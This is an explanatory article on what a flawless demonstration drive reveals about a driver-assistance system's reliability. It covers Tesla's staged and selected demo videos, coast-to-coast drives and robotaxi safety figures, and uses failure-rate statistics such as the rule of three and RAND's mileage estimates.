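# What a flawless demonstration drive shows about a driver-assistance system, and how low its failure rate must be for public release

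## What driver-assistance systems do and what counts as a failure

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates a car while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible for the car. An automated driving system does the same work within limits that its maker sets, and nobody has to stand ready to take over. Companies have both kinds on public roads and can promote either with a live drive, as Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, did when he broadcast a test of his company's software in 2023. If a car drives for 45 minutes in front of an audience without a mistake, should the company sell the system to everyone?

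A person who drove flawlessly in front of an examiner would get a licence. Whether a driver-assistance system that does the same in a demonstration is ready for public release depends on what counts as a mistake, and on how rare mistakes must be when a million or more cars run the same software in everyday use.

### Who is driving

Driving features are usually classified using the J3016 standard from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts them into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2 the human is driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", according to SAE's one-page public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). A typical Level 2 feature keeps the car centred in its lane while managing its speed behind the car ahead. From Level 3 upwards the person is not driving while the feature is on. A Level 3 feature, such as one for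 traffic jams, can still require the person to take over. A Level 4 feature never requires that, but it works only under limited conditions. The chart's example is a local driverless taxi, which may not have pedals. A Level 5 feature would work the same way everywhere and in all weather. Levels 2 and 4 matter most for the question of release because Tesla and Waymo, the companies with the most data, run systems at those levels.

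The practical difference is who catches an error. Under the full standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), avoiding crashes is the human driver's job at Level 2 and part of the system's job from Level 3 up. So a Level 2 system could make a dangerous error every week and hurt nobody, as long as its driver always reacted in time.

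Legal responsibility follows the same line, at least for driver assistance. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system in April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. It classes the system as driver assistance and holds the driver responsible, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026) on the motoring site paultan.org. The driver is also fully responsible in China and the US, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026). At Level 4 the people in the car are passengers, and the duty to drive safely passes in practice to the company behind the system. Local law, not SAE's levels, determines who pays or stands trial after a crash. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, offers a decent rule of thumb that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving, but adds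 that the law may use the word more broadly.

A system's automation level describes the human's role, not how well the software drives, though people often read it as a grade. For example, Tesla's latest release, version 15, brings the software from the company's driverless taxis to its customers' cars, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*. Customers must supervise this software, even though nobody supervises it in the taxis. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, expects the first customer cars to run without a driver around the second quarter of 2027, and only once they operate inside Tesla's service areas and under its fleet management.

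### What is on the road in December 2026

Tesla sells its Level 2 system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, although it is not fully self-driving and a driver must supervise it. Musk told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) gives Tesla's own count for the third quarter as 1.74 million, up from 1.04 million a year earlier. The count includes outright purchases and monthly subscriptions but not free trials. Tesla now delivers about three quarters of its new cars in North America with FSD. Twelve EU countries allow it under the name Tesla Assisted Driving, and on 4 December Tesla began offering a version in mainland China that requires both hands on the wheel.

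Tesla began releasing version 15 to members of an early-access programme on 21 November 2026 and plans a wide release in December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Musk also said at the shareholder meeting that he would be "shocked" if the system did not work unsupervised everywhere on Earth in 2027. In April he had said that customers would probably get unsupervised driving in the last quarter of 2026, but they do not have it yet.

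Tesla's driverless taxis are a separate product. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that they serve five cities in Texas (Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio) and three in Florida (Tampa, Orlando and Miami). Some are ordinary Model Y cars, and others are Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla also runs the service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with supervising drivers because of California's rules. The same brand name therefore covers both supervised and driverless cars, which makes the mileage figures hard to interpret. Tesla announced 10 million autonomous taxi miles on 2 December, but Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised miles.

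Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a taxi service and sells no cars to the public. It operates in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that Waymo was giving 500,000 paid driverless rides a week by March 2026, twice as many as less than a year earlier. Waymo's latest safety analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. In Texas, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in mid-November and Waymo had 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though registered vehicles are not necessarily carrying riders.

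### From discomfort to death

Problems with a driver-assistance system can be ranked in six levels of seriousness. The lowest is discomfort, such as when the car brakes for no reason, hesitates at a junction or picks an odd speed. Next is an intervention, which is any moment when a human takes control from the system, whether or not a crash would have followed. The third level is a critical failure, a system error that would probably cause a crash if nobody corrected it. The top three levels are a crash, an injury and a death.

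On an imaginary 45-minute drive, the car brakes hard for a shadow. It then sits at a junction until the driver loses patience and briefly takes over. Later it starts to turn left across an oncoming motorcycle, and the driver grabs the wheel. The company could truthfully advertise this as a drive without a crash. An engineer would count two interventions, one of them for a critical failure, and one critical failure is a terrible result for less than an hour of driving. Without the motorcycle incident, the drive would count as flawless if only critical failures mattered, but it would still include one intervention.

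Interventions and critical failures overlap only partly. Many interventions have nothing to do with danger. A shareholder from Mexico City, for example, told Musk at the December meeting that FSD works well there but that drivers still have to help when leaving and when parking. A critical failure can also pass without an intervention. If the car drifts towards the next lane while its driver is looking elsewhere, and a trucker in that lane brakes in time, there is no takeover or crash to log. People probably quote intervention counts so often because they are easy to collect, but the counts can overstate or understate the danger.

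The meaning of Tesla's headline claim for version 15 depends on which events count as failures. In the release notes, Tesla credits a new vision component with improving "the critical intervention rate by 25x". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or given the rate it started from. The term presumably means something close to a takeover that prevented a crash, in which case somebody at Tesla has to judge what would have happened otherwise. The missing starting rate matters even more, because a 25-fold gain could take a system from one such event per 100 miles to one per 2,500, or from one per 10,000 miles to one per 250,000. The first system would still need a very alert driver. Phil Duan, a self-driving lead at Tesla, added that the improvement is hard to notice on any single drive and shows up only over millions of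 miles. The same difficulty applies to anyone trying to judge a driver-assistance system from the passenger seat.

Crashes are easier to count, but they vary widely in severity. According to the Los Angeles Times, around 80% of the Waymo crashes reported in Los Angeles County in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. For driver assistance, someone must also decide which crashes to attribute to the system. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. Without a rule like this, a crash would not count against the system if the driver took over just before impact.

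### Failure rate, exposure and nines

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of driving in which failures could have happened. Miles are the usual unit, though hours or trips also work. If a thousand cars each drive 30 miles in a day, their total exposure is 30,000 miles. If they have six critical failures that day, the rate is 6 ÷ 30,000, or one per 5,000 miles. A 45-minute demonstration at an average of 25 miles per hour adds about 19 miles of exposure.

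Engineers often express very low failure rates in nines. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three nines, meaning one failure in 1,000 units, and each further nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. As a formula, with *p* for the chance of failure per unit:

number of nines = −log₁₀(*p*)

The same system can have a different number of nines depending on the unit used to count failures. Imagine a system with one critical failure per 1,000 miles. Counted per mile, it has three nines. If its average trip is 10 miles, it fails on about one trip in 100 and has only two nines per trip. At 30 miles per hour, 1,000 miles takes 120,000 seconds, so if the system makes one decision a second, it fails once in 120,000 decisions and has slightly better than five nines per decision. A claim that a system is "99.999% reliable" is therefore close to meaningless without a unit, and a company that wants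 to impress will be tempted to choose the smallest one.

### How often people crash

The natural comparison for a driver-assistance system's failure rate is the record of human drivers. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, publishes the official figures. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), its latest full count, reports 39,254 deaths, about 2.42 million people injured and 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion vehicle miles. NHTSA publishes the death and injury rates, while the crash rate below is its crash count divided by its mileage. The death rates for 2025 and 2026 are estimates, the first from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) and the second from its November press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Reports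 Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

| Event on US roads | Period | Per 100 million miles | Miles per event | Nines per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 2024 | 188 | 533,000 | 5.7 |
| Person injured | 2024 | 74 | 1.36 million | 6.1 |
| Death | 2024 | 1.19 | 84 million | 7.9 |
| Death (estimate) | 2025 | 1.10 | 91 million | 8.0 |
| Death (estimate) | January–June 2026 | 1.02 | 98 million | 8.0 |

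The last row makes 2026 look slightly better than it should. In both 2024 and 2025, the death rate was lower in the first half of the year than in the second, so 1.02 should be compared with the 1.05 of early 2025, not the full-year 1.10.

Human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, achieve nearly six nines of reliability per mile if a failure is a police-reported crash, and about eight if it is a death. That is a much harder standard to meet than everyday experience of bad driving suggests.

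A company that reports on its fleet counts every crash that one of its cars is in. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the matching human figure is the number of vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit that compiles accident statistics, reports that the 6.18 million police-reported crashes of 2024 involved about 10.9 million vehicles. On NHTSA's mileage, that is one involvement per 301,000 miles, compared with one crash per 533,000 miles. Many minor crashes also never reach the police. With those included, NSC estimates 13.1 million crashes and 23.3 million vehicles, or roughly one involvement per 141,000 miles. Comparing a fleet's record of every crash, however minor, with the 533,000-mile figure makes the fleet look nearly four times worse than a like-for-like comparison would.

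Even the number of deaths depends somewhat on the counting rule. NHTSA counts people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road, while NSC counts deaths up to a year after the crash and reports 42,789 for 2024. The death rate varies far more by state. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 Rhode Island had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico had 1.59. A system that exactly matched the national average would therefore be more than twice as deadly as drivers in Rhode Island but safer than drivers in New Mexico.

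## What a demonstration drive can and cannot show

The US crash figures are based on more than three trillion miles of driving. A demonstration drive covers perhaps 20 miles, and the company giving it usually decides which 20. The drive is a sample, and its result means little to an outsider who doesn't know how it was chosen. The outsider would need to know who chose the route, hour and weather, whether the car had practised and on which software, who sat ready to take over, and how many other drives the company did not disclose. Most of these choices flatter the system, though a few can make it look worse than it is.

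### Elon Musk's live drive of August 2023

On the evening of 25 August 2023, Musk sat in the driver's seat of a Tesla Model S, held up his phone and streamed 45 minutes of driving around Palo Alto, California, on X. The car ran an early build of FSD version 12, which replaced hand-written driving rules with neural networks trained on video. Even Tesla's beta testers did not have it yet, according to Vice's *Elon Musk Stops Self-Driving Tesla From Lurching Into Intersection In Demo*. Elluswamy, who already ran the software team, sat beside him.

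The drive went fairly well for nearly 20 minutes. The car steered round roadworks that Musk said it had never seen, slowed for speed bumps and gave way to cyclists, as Tesla North reported in *Elon Musk Demos Tesla's FSD 12 in Palo Alto Test Drive* (2023). Then it stopped at a red light in a lane for going straight on. At 19 minutes and 50 seconds, according to 404 Media's *Elon Musk Shows Self-Driving Tesla Accelerating Into Oncoming Traffic*, traffic turning left got a green arrow, and Musk's car started towards the turning cars while its own light was still red. Musk said "Oh, intervention" and braked. "That's why we've not released this to the public yet," he added.

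The drive therefore had one intervention, but the car made at least two other mistakes. At about 1:45 it drove into the wrong lane and then corrected itself, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk's Tesla 'FSD' V12 Demonstration Shows More 'FSD' Flaws*. If another car had been coming the other way, that could have been a second critical failure. The Tesla also rolled over the line at a stop sign, as Kothari (2023) noted in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*. Elluswamy responded that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop.

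If the route had missed the junction with the green arrow, more than 10 million viewers, by the usual count, would have seen a drive with no interventions, and the car would have had the same fault. Even on the same route, arriving half a minute later might have hidden the fault, because it appeared only when the car was waiting at a red light while other traffic got an arrow. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one 45-minute drive in four meets that combination of lights and that the software gets it wrong half the time. Seven drives in eight would then not show the fault. Tesla could have given one demonstration a day from Monday to Friday with a slightly better than even chance of never showing it.

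According to Electrek, the passenger said that this version had "a slight regression with traffic lights", which suggests that the team already knew about the problem from its own tests. Tesla would therefore probably have lost little information if the drive had been clean, but the public would not have learned of the problem.

A clean pass through the same junction would not have shown that the system could handle it reliably either. AMCI Testing, an independent firm, drove FSD for more than 1,000 miles in 2024. Its director, Guy Mangiamele, said that the system could get through the same stretch of road or junction many times and then inexplicably fail (quoted in Dnistran, 2025, *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive*).

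### Who picks the road and the weather

Musk said on the stream that he and Elluswamy had "just dropped a random pin at Stanford", which would have made the drive hard to rehearse. But Stanford is a short drive from Tesla's engineering headquarters, in the area Tesla's engineers know best, and the afternoon was sunny.

Tesla may also have given those roads special treatment. Business Insider interviewed more than a dozen current and former Tesla employees in 2024, and Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers* (2024) summarises what they said. According to them, staff who label video clips to train the software gave priority to clips from Musk's own cars and from "VIP" drivers, mostly people who post FSD videos online. Several had worked on routes around Tesla's, SpaceX's and Twitter's premises. Some employees thought it sensible to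 prioritise video-makers, since those drivers push the system to its limits. The car can therefore perform best on the roads where people film it, even if nobody cheats. Buyers elsewhere may get much worse results, as Electrek's own writer did in Quebec.

Weather can matter even more than the road. In December 2024, Alex Roy, an investor and former executive at the self-driving developer Argo AI, set out from California for New York to see how far FSD version 13 could get. The system drove 99.51% of the first 1,997 miles. Then, in an Indiana rainstorm, the software switched itself off so often that Roy gave up. In *Tesla FSD Cannonball Run 002*, his account of the drive, he estimates that the figure for the whole trip would probably have been below 70%. If the weather had stayed dry, he might have reported 99.5% in good faith.

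The result of a drive tends to match what the person choosing the route hopes to find, so the choice of route can also make a system look worse than it would on an average trip. Roy deliberately drove into the storm to find the system's limits. A critic who filmed only unprotected left turns in heavy rain would record plenty of failures but learn very little about the average trip.

### Tesla's 2016 video

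In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through streets and stopping at lights while the man in the driver's seat did nothing. According to the opening text, he was there only for legal reasons and the car was driving itself. In July 2022 Elluswamy testified about how Tesla had made the video, in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla had crashed in 2018.

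*Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Tesla used 3D mapping on a fixed route from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers had to take over during test runs, and the car hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking with no driver. Elluswamy agreed that the video did not show what a production car could do at the time. He said its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system".

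Musk oversaw the video and dictated its opening text, according to internal emails described in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023). Carscoops quotes him telling the team that "since this is a demo, it is fine to hardcode some of it", because Tesla would put in production code later. He also wrote that he would be telling the world what the car *will* be able to do, but the text he dictated was in the present tense.

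Rehearsing on a fixed route makes a system look more reliable than it would be elsewhere, because engineers can fix every problem on that route, if necessary with code for a single junction, and the fixes need not work anywhere else. Using a prepared map is fair if the finished product will also have one, as many driverless cars do. Tesla's customers were not getting one, so the video tested a different product from theirs.

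The choice of software version can bias a demonstration in either direction. The 2016 car was better than anything Tesla sold. The 2023 car ran an unfinished build, so it may well have performed worse than the version 12 that customers eventually received. New software can also lose a skill that the old software had, as the remark about a regression shows, so a clean drive on one version is weak evidence about the next.

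### The drives that nobody publishes

Suppose a company wants a clean video of a system that fails in half of all drives. It sends the car out, and if something goes wrong it deletes the footage and tries again. The chance that three attempts all fail is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, so the company gets its video within three attempts with a probability of 87.5%. More generally, if a system fails in a fraction *f* of drives and the attempts are independent:

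chance of at least one clean drive in *n* attempts = 1 − *f*ⁿ

Even a system that fails nine drives in ten has a 65% chance of a clean one within ten attempts.

A viewer should conclude less from the video if the company could choose it from several attempts. Suppose a viewer thinks the system is equally likely to be excellent, failing once in 1,000 drives, or hopeless, failing on half its drives. If the company announces a single drive in advance and it goes well, the probability that the system is excellent rises from 50% to 67%. If the company had up to three attempts and showed only the one that worked, the probability rises to just 53%. With up to ten attempts, it stays close to 50%, because the hopeless system would almost certainly have produced a clean video too.

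According to Stumpf (2023), *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*, Tesla's reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles show that its cars drove 550 miles in automated mode in 2016, with about 2.94 miles between interventions. They drove 530 of those miles in October, in the days before Tesla released its Autopilot video. If interventions came at random at that rate, a car would complete a ten-mile route without one only about one time in 30. But 530 miles allows 53 attempts, and the chance that at least one would succeed is 83%. This is a rough estimate, because the ten miles is an assumption and Tesla presumably fixed problems between attempts. Even so, a car that needed help every three miles could plausibly have produced a flawless film through repeated attempts alone.

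Roboticists have the same problem with their videos. *Steps Towards Best Practices For Robot Videos* (2020) recommends recording every trial and, where a video shows only successes, stating how many attempts they took. Reporting that number would fix most of the problem, but researchers still often leave it out. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites inadequate reporting of trial counts, starting conditions and failures. It also notes that trials can be correlated when they share a set-up or an operator. A 45-minute drive with one car and one driver on one sunny afternoon therefore cannot count as 45 independent one-minute tests.

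Reported drives can be a selected sample even when every driver is honest. If 1,000 owners each try a 3,000-mile drive with software that needs help once per 1,000 miles on average, about 50 of them will finish without touching the controls. A reader of the news would see only those successes, because the other 950 trips were too ordinary to report.

### The person ready to take over

Most demonstrations on public roads have someone on board who can take control. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) notes that the literature on such events treats this person as the central safety measure. To judge the software, an observer has to know about every takeover, and a passenger may not notice them all.

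Uber made its self-driving cars more comfortable but more dangerous as it prepared for a demonstration. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Citing employees and internal documents, Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that Uber had turned off emergency braking features that could have avoided hitting people, partly to give its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smooth ride planned for around April. Brad Templeton explains the logic in 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*. He argues that with the team's leaders as safety drivers, the chief executive would never have noticed them intervening unless they had to do it too often.

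The supervisor's judgement also affects the count. A nervous driver makes the software look worse by taking over unnecessarily, while a driver who wants a perfect score makes it look better by waiting longer, which may be unsafe. Roy warns in his first report, *We Set The First Tesla FSD Cannonball Run Record*, that several developers have undertrained their test drivers or given them incentives not to intervene.

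### Coast to coast, 1995 to 2026

Longer drives leave less room for luck, and crossing the United States has been the favourite demonstration for three decades. In July 1995 two Carnegie Mellon University researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan called Navlab 5. A computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, according to *Back to the Future* (Crowe and Jochem, 2015). The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, so the percentage describes only steering, almost all of it on highways.

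The table compares the 1995 trip with later ones. The 2015 figure is for a car from the parts supplier Delphi and comes from Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The other four drives used Tesla's FSD.

| Drive | Miles | Share driven by computer | Human takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navlab 5, July 1995 (steering only) | 2,849 | 98.2% | Number not given |
| Delphi, 2015 | 3,400 | 99% | Number not given |
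| Roy, FSD 12.5, December 2024 | 2,833 | 98.52% | 32, of which 21 for charging |
| Roy, FSD 13.2, December 2024 | 1,997 (abandoned) | 99.51% | 14, of which 8 for charging |
| David Moss, FSD 14.2, around New Year 2026 | 2,732 | 100% | None reported |
| Roy, FSD 14.2, January 2026 | 3,081 | 100% | None, apart from an accidental touch of the wheel |

Computers drove almost the same percentage of miles in the 1995 minivan and the Tesla of December 2024, although the minivan could not brake and the Tesla handled city streets, so this percentage is a poor measure of progress. It also does not give a failure rate, because the 52 miles that humans steered in 1995 could have been one long stretch of fresh tarmac without lane markings or 50 separate lapses. AGI Friday's *Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention* converts the 98.2% into 1.7 nines, which works only if each mile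 steered by a human counts as one failure.

Roy's breakdown of his takeovers is more useful. Seven of the 32 takeovers on his first trip were for safety, or one per 405 miles. The January 2026 trip had none, even though it included snow. Hurd (2026), in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York*, reports that Roy had footage of the whole drive from two cameras. Together, these are good evidence that the system improved. But the rules still left the team some room to protect its result. When the team left a member behind at a rest stop in Pennsylvania, the others made a 90-minute detour to collect him rather than switch the system off.

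Moss, who sells lidar equipment, had finished his coast-to-coast drive a few weeks earlier. He has since reported 20,000 miles without an intervention, according to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*. DIY Wrap Club, a company blog, reports that he planned his route to avoid border checkpoints and other places known to force a takeover. Avoiding them was reasonable for someone protecting a streak, but it removed some of the hardest moments from the sample.

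Tesla says in *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) that Moss's crossing "demonstrates the reliability, capability and ease" of its system. The claim about capability is fair, but reliability is a rate, and one owner out of more than a million cannot establish it, particularly one who became known because his streak was so long. Even 20,000 miles is only a fifteenth of the distance an average American vehicle covers between police-reported crashes.

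Justin Demaree, a Tesla enthusiast who makes videos, said that FSD had recently taken him 1,000 miles from Florida to Indiana without a takeover. In September 2025 he set off from San Diego for the East Coast. After about 60 miles the car, travelling at roughly 75 miles per hour, hit a metal ramp lying on the highway. Dnistran reports that the software neither braked nor swerved. Because Demaree published the video, his failed trip is more useful to other people than many successful ones.

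### What a demonstration is good for

One success is enough to prove that something can be done. Pomerleau and Jochem set out to show that automated highway driving was practical and to collect data on road types new to their software, and they did both. Low sun, shadows and missing lane markings forced them to take the wheel, so they also learned what to fix. Roy's drive in 2026 likewise proved that a production Tesla could cross the country without help, which Musk had promised for 2017.

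A single failure in a demonstration may also be enough to refute a strong claim. After Musk's 2023 drive, Dan O'Dowd, a software executive who wants FSD banned, posted the red-light clip. Musk's fans replied that one incident in 40 minutes was pretty good. That is defensible as praise for an experimental system, but it would be hopeless as an argument for release. Suppose somebody had claimed that this build had a critical failure only once per 100,000 miles, which is still about three times as often as American vehicles get into police-reported crashes. If the claim were true, the chance of seeing such a failure in a 19-mile drive would be about one in 5,300. A clean drive would have barely supported the claim, since a system that fails every 100 miles completes 19 miles without a failure more than four times in five.

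The weight of a successful drive as evidence depends largely on how little control the company had over it. A drive deserves more weight if an outsider chooses the destination after getting in, if it goes ahead in the rain, and if the result is published whatever happens. Roy's series meets much of that standard. He set his rules in advance, published the abandoned trip and used a car that anyone could buy, although he still decided when to intervene. A driverless taxi service goes further, because thousands of strangers choose the trips every day and nobody sits ready at the wheel. The operator still decides where the cars may go, however, and can take them off the road before a storm.

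An honest demonstration can mislead an expert about how much work is left. In 2013 a friend at Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, took the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy for a half-hour ride around Palo Alto. The car needed no interventions, and Karpathy concluded that self-driving was imminent. He later led Tesla's AI team for five years. In June 2025 he told an audience that the problem was still unsolved, as Electrek reported in *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025). By then Waymo had more than 1,000 cars carrying paying passengers.

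## How much a failure-free run proves statistically

Karpathy's half-hour ride covered perhaps 15 miles. Even if nobody had rehearsed the route or discarded earlier attempts, so that the ride was a fair sample of the car's driving, he could have learned very little about its failure rate from 15 miles without a failure.

### The rule of three

Take a system that fails at a constant rate of λ (the Greek letter lambda) failures per mile, where one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. Its chance of completing one mile without a failure is 1 − λ. For *n* miles in a row, multiply that number by itself *n* times. When λ is small, the result is almost exactly:

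chance of no failure in *n* miles = e^(−λn)

Even a car that fails once every 10 miles on average (λ = 0.1) has about a 22% chance of completing a 15-mile ride without a failure, since λn is 1.5 and e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22.

To turn a clean run into a claim about the system, look for the highest failure rate that the run leaves plausible. By convention, a rate stops being plausible if it would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives λn = 2.996, which is close enough to 3 to write:

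upper bound on the failure rate = 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 15 miles without a failure, the bound is 3/15, so the ride rules out only rates higher than one failure per 5 miles. Karpathy's experience is still compatible with a useless car that fails every six miles on average.

The 5% convention is the same as 95% confidence. It means that if the true rate were worse than one failure per 5 miles, at most 5% of 15-mile runs would have no failures. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this particular car fails less than once per 5 miles, but that probability also depends on how good the car seemed before the drive.

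If the run includes one failure, the bound comes from the chance of at most one failure in *n* miles, which is e^(−λn) × (1 + λn). This falls to 5% when λn is 4.74, so fifteen miles with one failure give an upper bound of about one failure per 3 miles. With two failures, λn must reach 6.30, and with three, 7.75. A system that fails three times therefore needs about 2.6 times as many miles as a failure-free one to reach the same bound.

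A clean drive gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, but a drive with a failure also gives a lower bound. Musk's 2023 drive had one critical failure, which he had to stop, in about 19 miles. The upper bound is one failure per 4 miles. The lower bound is one per 370 miles, because at any lower rate the chance of seeing a failure on that drive would have been under 5%.

### Tesla's 380,000 driverless miles

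Tesla reported a far longer run on its July 2026 earnings call. Elluswamy told investors that the company's unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that the robotaxi service had carried paying customers 2.5 million miles in total, most of them with a safety monitor in the car.

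If the 380,000 miles were clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one notable incident per 127,000 miles. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) cites an estimate from Tesla's safety page that people in the US have a minor collision about once per 229,000 miles. A robotaxi with that collision rate would have a 19% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a minor collision, since e^(−380/229) is 0.19. To rule out the human rate with 95% confidence, Tesla needed about three times 229,000, or 686,000 clean miles, and in July it had 55% of that.

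The claim was still evidence that the robotaxis were probably no more than 1.8 times as crash-prone as human drivers. A 15-mile demonstration provides far weaker evidence. Tesla also soon covered the distance needed, as its unsupervised total had passed one million miles by 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

The word "notable" is the weaker part of the claim. Elluswamy said that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", so there had been incidents, and someone at Tesla judged them not notable. Outsiders could not easily check that judgment, because NHTSA's confidentiality rules allow Tesla to report a crash but withhold the description of what happened (Fortune, 2026).

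Leaving out crashes in which someone else hit the robotaxi also skews the comparison with human drivers. Tesla bases its human figure on government estimates of the number of vehicles involved in crashes, whoever caused them, so a car struck from behind at a red light counts. If half of the vehicles in the human figure were merely hit by others (a hypothetical share), the matching human rate would be one crash per 458,000 miles, and the chance of driving 380,000 miles without a counted crash by luck would rise from 19% to 44%.

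The 229,000 figure is partly guesswork, because the government data Tesla uses cover only crashes serious enough for a vehicle to be towed away. Tesla estimates minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. The figure also includes motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. O'Kane reports another figure of 178,000 miles, apparently for other roads, which lowers the chance of a clean run by luck to 12%. So including motorways makes the test harder for Tesla if its robotaxis mostly keep to surface streets. But The Standard reports that in several cities Tesla confined the service to outlying neighbourhoods with less traffic, which presumably made the miles easier than the average American's.

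### Zeros that are stronger than others

By October 2026 Tesla was publishing figures that are easier to test. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises the company's safety report on 3.1 million miles driven between 22 January and 18 October with no safety employee on board. Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, and estimates how many of each human drivers would have caused over the same distance. If the robotaxis were no better than people, the chance of seeing zero is e raised to minus the expected number:

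| Type of collision | Expected from human drivers | Robotaxis | Chance of zero by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an injury | 9.1 | 0 | 1 in 9,000 |
| With an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 0 | 1.7% |
| With a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 0 | 59% |

The same clean record is very strong evidence about injuries, decent evidence about airbag deployments and almost no evidence about pedestrians and cyclists. The injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. In one example Tesla gives, another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. Someone went to hospital, but the crash did not count. Even if applying this rule to human drivers would halve their figure to 4.55, the chance of recording zero by luck would be only about 1%.

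A long run without a failure can also prove less than it seems to. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European approval, reports more than 793,000 supervised test miles in eight countries without a collision due to FSD's performance. The dashboard splits about 756,000 European test miles by type of road and gives collision rates for Europeans driving modern Teslas by hand. At those rates, manual drivers would average about 0.6 minor collisions over the same distance and mix of roads, so they would have a 55% chance of matching the test fleet's record. The test cars also had engineers ready to take over.

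### RAND's three questions

Collisions are fairly common, so a company can drive enough miles to estimate how often its cars have them, but estimating the rate of deaths is much harder. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives the number of miles a self-driving fleet would need to drive to demonstrate its safety. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes. Researchers who compared them with human drivers could not draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

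RAND first asked how many clean miles would show that a failure rate is below some benchmark. The answer is a more general version of the rule of three. With *C* for the confidence level and *R* for reliability, the chance of completing one mile without a failure:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a system is at least that safe, its developer needs 275 million miles without a death. That distance falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level Kalra and Paddock note carmakers sometimes use for components, and rises to about 420 million at 99%.

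No real system will be perfect over such distances, so RAND next asked how many miles it takes to measure a failure rate to a chosen precision. The relative error of a count shrinks with the square root of the number of events. For a precision of δ, the developer needs (*z*/δ)² failures, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and so:

*n* = (*z*/δ)² / λ

Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, a fleet would reach that number after about 8.8 billion miles.

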